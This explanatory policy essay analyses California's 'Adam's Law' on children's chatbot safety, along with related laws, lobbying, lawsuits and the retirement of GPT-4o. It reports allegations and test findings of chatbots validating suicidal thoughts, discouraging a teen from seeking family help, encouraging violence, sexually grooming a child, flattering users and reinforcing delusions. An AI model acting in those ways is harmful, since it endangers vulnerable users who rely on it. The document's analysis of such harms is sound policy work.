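The time limits will rarely affect a typical teenager, because teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day, according to OpenAI. The two-hour limit also applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's.

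As an exception, an operator may switch memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if it has controls that stop memory from weakening its safety measures. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), argues that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. But in the *DelusionEval* tests, models behaved worse when they had more of the earlier conversation to read. An operator can reduce this conflict by letting a separate safety system read past conversations without giving them to the model that writes the replies. The law allows this for every child, because its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

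Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. Among other things, the chatbot must not:

- encourage self-harm, disordered eating, drug or alcohol use, or violence
- discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to an adult
- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express romantic interest, or encourage reliance on it for emotional support
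- suggest that the child needs to keep coming back
- use excessive praise or flattery

Several of the 14 listed behaviours resemble the eight that Akpinar and colleagues built detectors for, so operators could monitor them with existing methods. The list does not include delusion reinforcement. If a 16-year-old believes the neighbours are signalling with their porch light, a chatbot that calmly agrees does none of the 14 things. The operator might still have to address this risk as a psychological harm in its assessment.

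Under the final text of California's chatbot legislation, an operator facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. This is less strict than Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

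### Audits, penalties and private lawsuits

Operators need their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if they enter the market later, and another every two years. They also need one before releasing a modification that their own assessment shows is riskier for children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

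The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The report must cover the testing of any safeguards, but the auditor does not have to rerun those tests or decide whether the chatbot is safe. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report only "for cause", with trade secrets redacted. The report then stays confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary. The attorney general may therefore need grounds for suspicion before seeing the best evidence. The summary should provide some grounds, since it must cover material departures from the law, and complaints from families could provide others.

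The text contains two versions of the audit section. One applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect, and the other if it does not. Only the second sets detailed rules on auditor independence, including a ban on payments that depend on the audit's result.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a single fault affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million if the violation was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional.

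Under Adam's Law, children who suffer actual harm can sue, or their parents can sue for them, if the operator broke the rules on crisis response, usage safeguards, default settings, AI notices or barred behaviour. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Families cannot sue under the law over a missing risk assessment, although they might use its absence as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Gizmodo cites a Politico report that amendments made days before the final vote narrowed the situations in which families could sue.

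### The reasonable child and the missing adults

The phrase "reasonable child" could exclude some of the children at greatest risk. Courts often judge conduct by how a reasonable person would act, but chatbots seem most dangerous to users who are already vulnerable. If a court reads the phrase to mean a typical child, an operator could argue that such a child would not become psychotic after a chatbot agreed with a strange idea. The text also supports asking what would happen to a reasonable child with the same condition as the user.

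Industry groups dislike the phrase "reasonable child" for the opposite reason. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that operators could hardly apply it because children differ so much in development and resilience. The problem arises mainly with delusions, emotional reliance and other psychological harm, because suicide and self-harm also count as physical harm, for which the law has no "reasonable child" test.

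Adults get no equivalent assessment. They would get most of the children's protections only if an operator chose to apply them to all users instead of determining users' ages. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy asked legislators to cover all users, and the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy organisation EPIC, covers everyone.

The objection to covering adults is that they should be free to choose what they talk about and for how long. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes content restrictions and universal age checks even in rules meant for children. The objection about adults' freedom applies much more strongly to a two-hour limit on their use than to testing how a chatbot treats a delusional adult before release, since a test doesn't prevent anyone from talking about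 anything.

### SB 243 and the provisions that legislators dropped

SB 243, the companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026, still protects adults in California. It requires every operator to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. Any user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also send annual data to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

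Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. It sets no separate start date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties. Unless legislators correct this, some protections for children will lapse in between.

The draft that the committee analysed in July differed from the signed law in several ways.

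| Subject | June 2026 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Annual, considering children's ages and data from actual use | Before each new or substantially modified release, without those requirements |
| Notifying a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat, or a helpline connection instead |
| Audits | Annual, with reports sent to the attorney general | Every two years, with full reports available only for cause |
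| Researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | No access |
| Incident reports | Outsiders could submit reports and read other people's | Outsiders can submit reports |
| Punitive damages | Expressly available | Not mentioned |
| Flattery | No excessive validation that serves mainly to increase engagement | No praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Romance and emotional reliance | Not expressly barred | Barred |

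Some of the changes improved the bill. An assessment before each release can catch a fault months earlier than an annual one would, and a tester can recognise disproportionate flattery without establishing its purpose. Most of the changes that weakened the bill reduce what outsiders can check.

### Who supported and shaped the laws

A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, saying it might unintentionally ban children from using chatbots altogether. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed a similar bill backed by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a joint ballot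 measure, which Common Sense Media (2026) described as requiring age checks and preventing manipulation through emotional dependency. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure and to how its backers had proposed it, and the two organisations halted it. SB 1119 then built on the measure's framework.

Adam's Law passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes Adam Raine's parents, who called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". Supporters of the June draft included Common Sense Media and the Los Angeles school district, while some children's groups wanted stronger rules. TechNet, an industry association, objected to the cost of audits, the overlap with SB 243, and time limits that would also apply to a 17-year-old doing schoolwork.

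OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August, the day the legislature passed it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, calls this a reversal because the company had argued against state AI laws a year earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the discussions. An operator that bans children escapes most of the law's duties but still has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Forlini is therefore only partly right that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18.

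OpenAI already had parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so compliance may cost it less than it would cost a smaller rival. Its support for the law is therefore weak evidence about whether the law is strict enough.

Other states have moved beyond disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies had heavy input into many state bills, and that some that became law exempt most of the popular chatbots.

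In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots within another service, which could exempt Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits, and the strictest limits let only the attorney general enforce the rules. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove who wrote it. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

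Google's paper on federal policy, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, treats chatbots as a consumer safety issue that existing law can handle, with amendments where necessary. It reserves new institutions for the most advanced models. A critic in Tech Policy Press objects that this division helps to define which harms deserve special attention. The merits of the division depend partly on how well existing law protects people whom chatbots harm.

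### Lawsuits against developers

NPR found at least 75 lawsuits in US courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes the main legal arguments. Claimants argue that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the company knew of a risk but failed to warn users. They also argue that the company was negligent, for example because it did not test adequately before release, or that it deceived people about safety. A bad test result can help the claimants, but a careful test followed by a correction may show that the company took reasonable care.

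Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch before a Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it, and that he had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards. The case was still pending in September 2026, and no court had ruled on the disputed facts.

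The parents of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had exploited and sexually groomed him. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's free speech defence at that early stage and let the case proceed under product liability law. In January 2026, the company settled with his family and others, including the family of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13. According to The American Prospect (2026), Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in all. The Setzer case settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused his death. The judge's ruling may influence other courts but does not bind them.

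In a third case, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man who died by suicide in October 2025, sued Google in March 2026. They allege that its Gemini chatbot encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google responded that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings in such cases could become safety standards in practice.

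In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over accusations that ChatGPT had advised the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). The investigation does not establish that the company broke the law.

Courts can obtain evidence that a system card omits. In the Raine case, the family's lawyers can question employees under oath and request the original schedule for testing GPT-4o, staff messages about it, and any automated warnings about Adam's account. If the family wins, the court can award damages and order changes to the product.

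The Raines have asked for age verification, parental controls, independent monitoring, and automatic ending of conversations about self-harm or suicide methods. The last request shows a risk of basing everyone's rules on one case. Ending a conversation abruptly might protect one user, but Morrin and co-authors warn that it could interrupt someone else's attempt to get help.

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has suffered serious harm, and they can take years. Confidentiality orders and settlements may keep the evidence from the public. People whose friendships have slowly faded are also unlikely to sue, because they would struggle to prove what they had lost or that a chatbot caused it.

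### Other legal routes

| Route | Whom it mainly protects | How soon it can help |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Users of any age in their states | Now, through negotiation or a lawsuit |
| Federal Trade Commission | Consumers nationally; its 2025 inquiry concerns minors | After it has gathered evidence and brought a case |
| Food and Drug Administration | People using products sold as treatment | Before a product that needs review goes on sale |
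| State limits on AI therapy | People offered therapy by AI | Now, in states with such laws |
| Pending federal bills | Mainly children | After Congress passes one |
| EU law | Users of any age in the EU | Now for banned manipulation; from December 2026 for new liability rules |

State attorneys general have made the demands closest to a release rule. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, asking them to test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional replies and publish the results before release. They also asked the companies to adopt recall procedures and notify users exposed to such replies. These requests cover adults and delusions, two of the gaps in Adam's Law. The letter is not binding, but attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws.

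The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 orders to seven companies require them to answer questions, but do not accuse them of wrongdoing or make them change their products. The commission can separately sue over unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for lonely teenagers while its own tests showed otherwise, that claim could be evidence of deception.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. When the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, it had not authorised any. A company selling a chatbot such as Therabot as a treatment for depression could need the FDA's approval. A general assistant can avoid review if its developer does not present it as treatment, although about a quarter of US adults use chatbots for mental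 health. The rule may place heavier duties on a product built and tested for patients than on one that people use in the same way without such testing.

State limits on AI therapy have a similar gap. In 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Nevada passed a related law. These laws can stop companies from selling unlicensed AI therapy, but they do not stop people from confiding in general chatbots.

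In Congress, a draft of the GUARD Act would have banned AI companions for minors, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025). The CHATBOT Act would instead require "family accounts" through which parents control children's use, as Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported in April. In September, NPR found no federal law governing AI systems. The Trump administration has asked Congress not to override state rules for children, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), so those rules look fairly secure for now, but rules that protect adults have no similar assurance.

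The EU's AI Act bans systems that cause significant harm through manipulative techniques or by exploiting a person's age or disability. A chatbot that pressed a lonely child to keep chatting might break this rule, but one that answered a delusional question badly without manipulating the user probably would not. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may help more people. It expressly covers software and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury, though lower wellbeing alone would not qualify. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, presume that a product was defective.

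### Monitoring and crisis help after release

Medicines offer a model for finding harms that release tests miss. A trial with a few thousand patients can overlook a rare side effect, so regulators keep collecting reports after a medicine goes on sale. They look for problems that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one product:

reporting ratio = share of one product's reports that mention a problem ÷ share of other products' reports that mention it

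Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one chatbot, 40 of which describe delusions, and 1,000 reports about other chatbots, 50 of which do. Delusions appear in 20% of the reports about the first chatbot and 5% of the reports about the others, a ratio of 4. That ratio would justify reading the conversations and comparing the models in a controlled test. It would not show that the first chatbot causes delusions four times as often, because a news story about one user could prompt others to report the same problem.

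California is building parts of such a system. Adam's Law requires operators that serve children to accept incident reports from outsiders, and the attorney general has to open a public complaints channel by 2028. The annual data under SB 243 will include the number of times operators referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean many distressed users, a sensitive detector or both, so interpreting it will require information about the detector and the number of users.

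Reports help future users more than a user already in danger, who needs a person to respond quickly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a separate bill that would stop a chatbot from replying after a credible sign of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Didi Hirsh Mental Health Services, which runs crisis services, sponsors the bill.

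OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If moderators spent ten minutes reviewing one conversation for each of these users, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. Pausing the conversation could also leave someone alone at a bad moment. Connecting the user to a crisis line while the chatbot stays available for simple, supportive replies would avoid this, but the crisis line would still need enough people to answer.

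### Withdrawing a model: GPT-4o

A developer can protect current users fastest by changing or withdrawing a model that it runs itself. But some users may be attached to the model that is harming others, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menus when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend or a source of support. Within days, OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers. It retired the model again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With around 800 million weekly users, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some again campaigned to keep it.

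Restoring the model in August relieved people who missed it, but it also kept available a model that, in Transluce's tests, reinforced delusions far more often than newer ones did. The protesters were sincerely attached to the model, but their protests were poor evidence that it was safe, because a user whose delusion it confirmed might also want it back.

The distress was also a harm caused by withdrawal, as it was for Soulmate's users when that app closed. A developer can reduce the shock by giving advance notice, letting users save old conversations, and offering human support to people who say they are struggling. If the model is actively encouraging suicide, though, the developer should remove it at once and concentrate on support afterwards, because weeks of notice would leave users exposed to it.

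For a less urgent fault, a company could also use a gradual withdrawal to measure the effects on users. OpenAI could have moved randomly chosen groups to the new model a week apart and compared their signs of crisis, sleep problems and contact with friends. Users who lost GPT-4o early might have had a bad first week and then done better than those still using it, or they might have remained worse off. The protests could not show whether users would end up better or worse off.

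Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT was also only a partial recall. OpenAI kept the model available to other companies through its API, where Transluce later tested it, so a companion app could keep using it after ChatGPT users had lost access.
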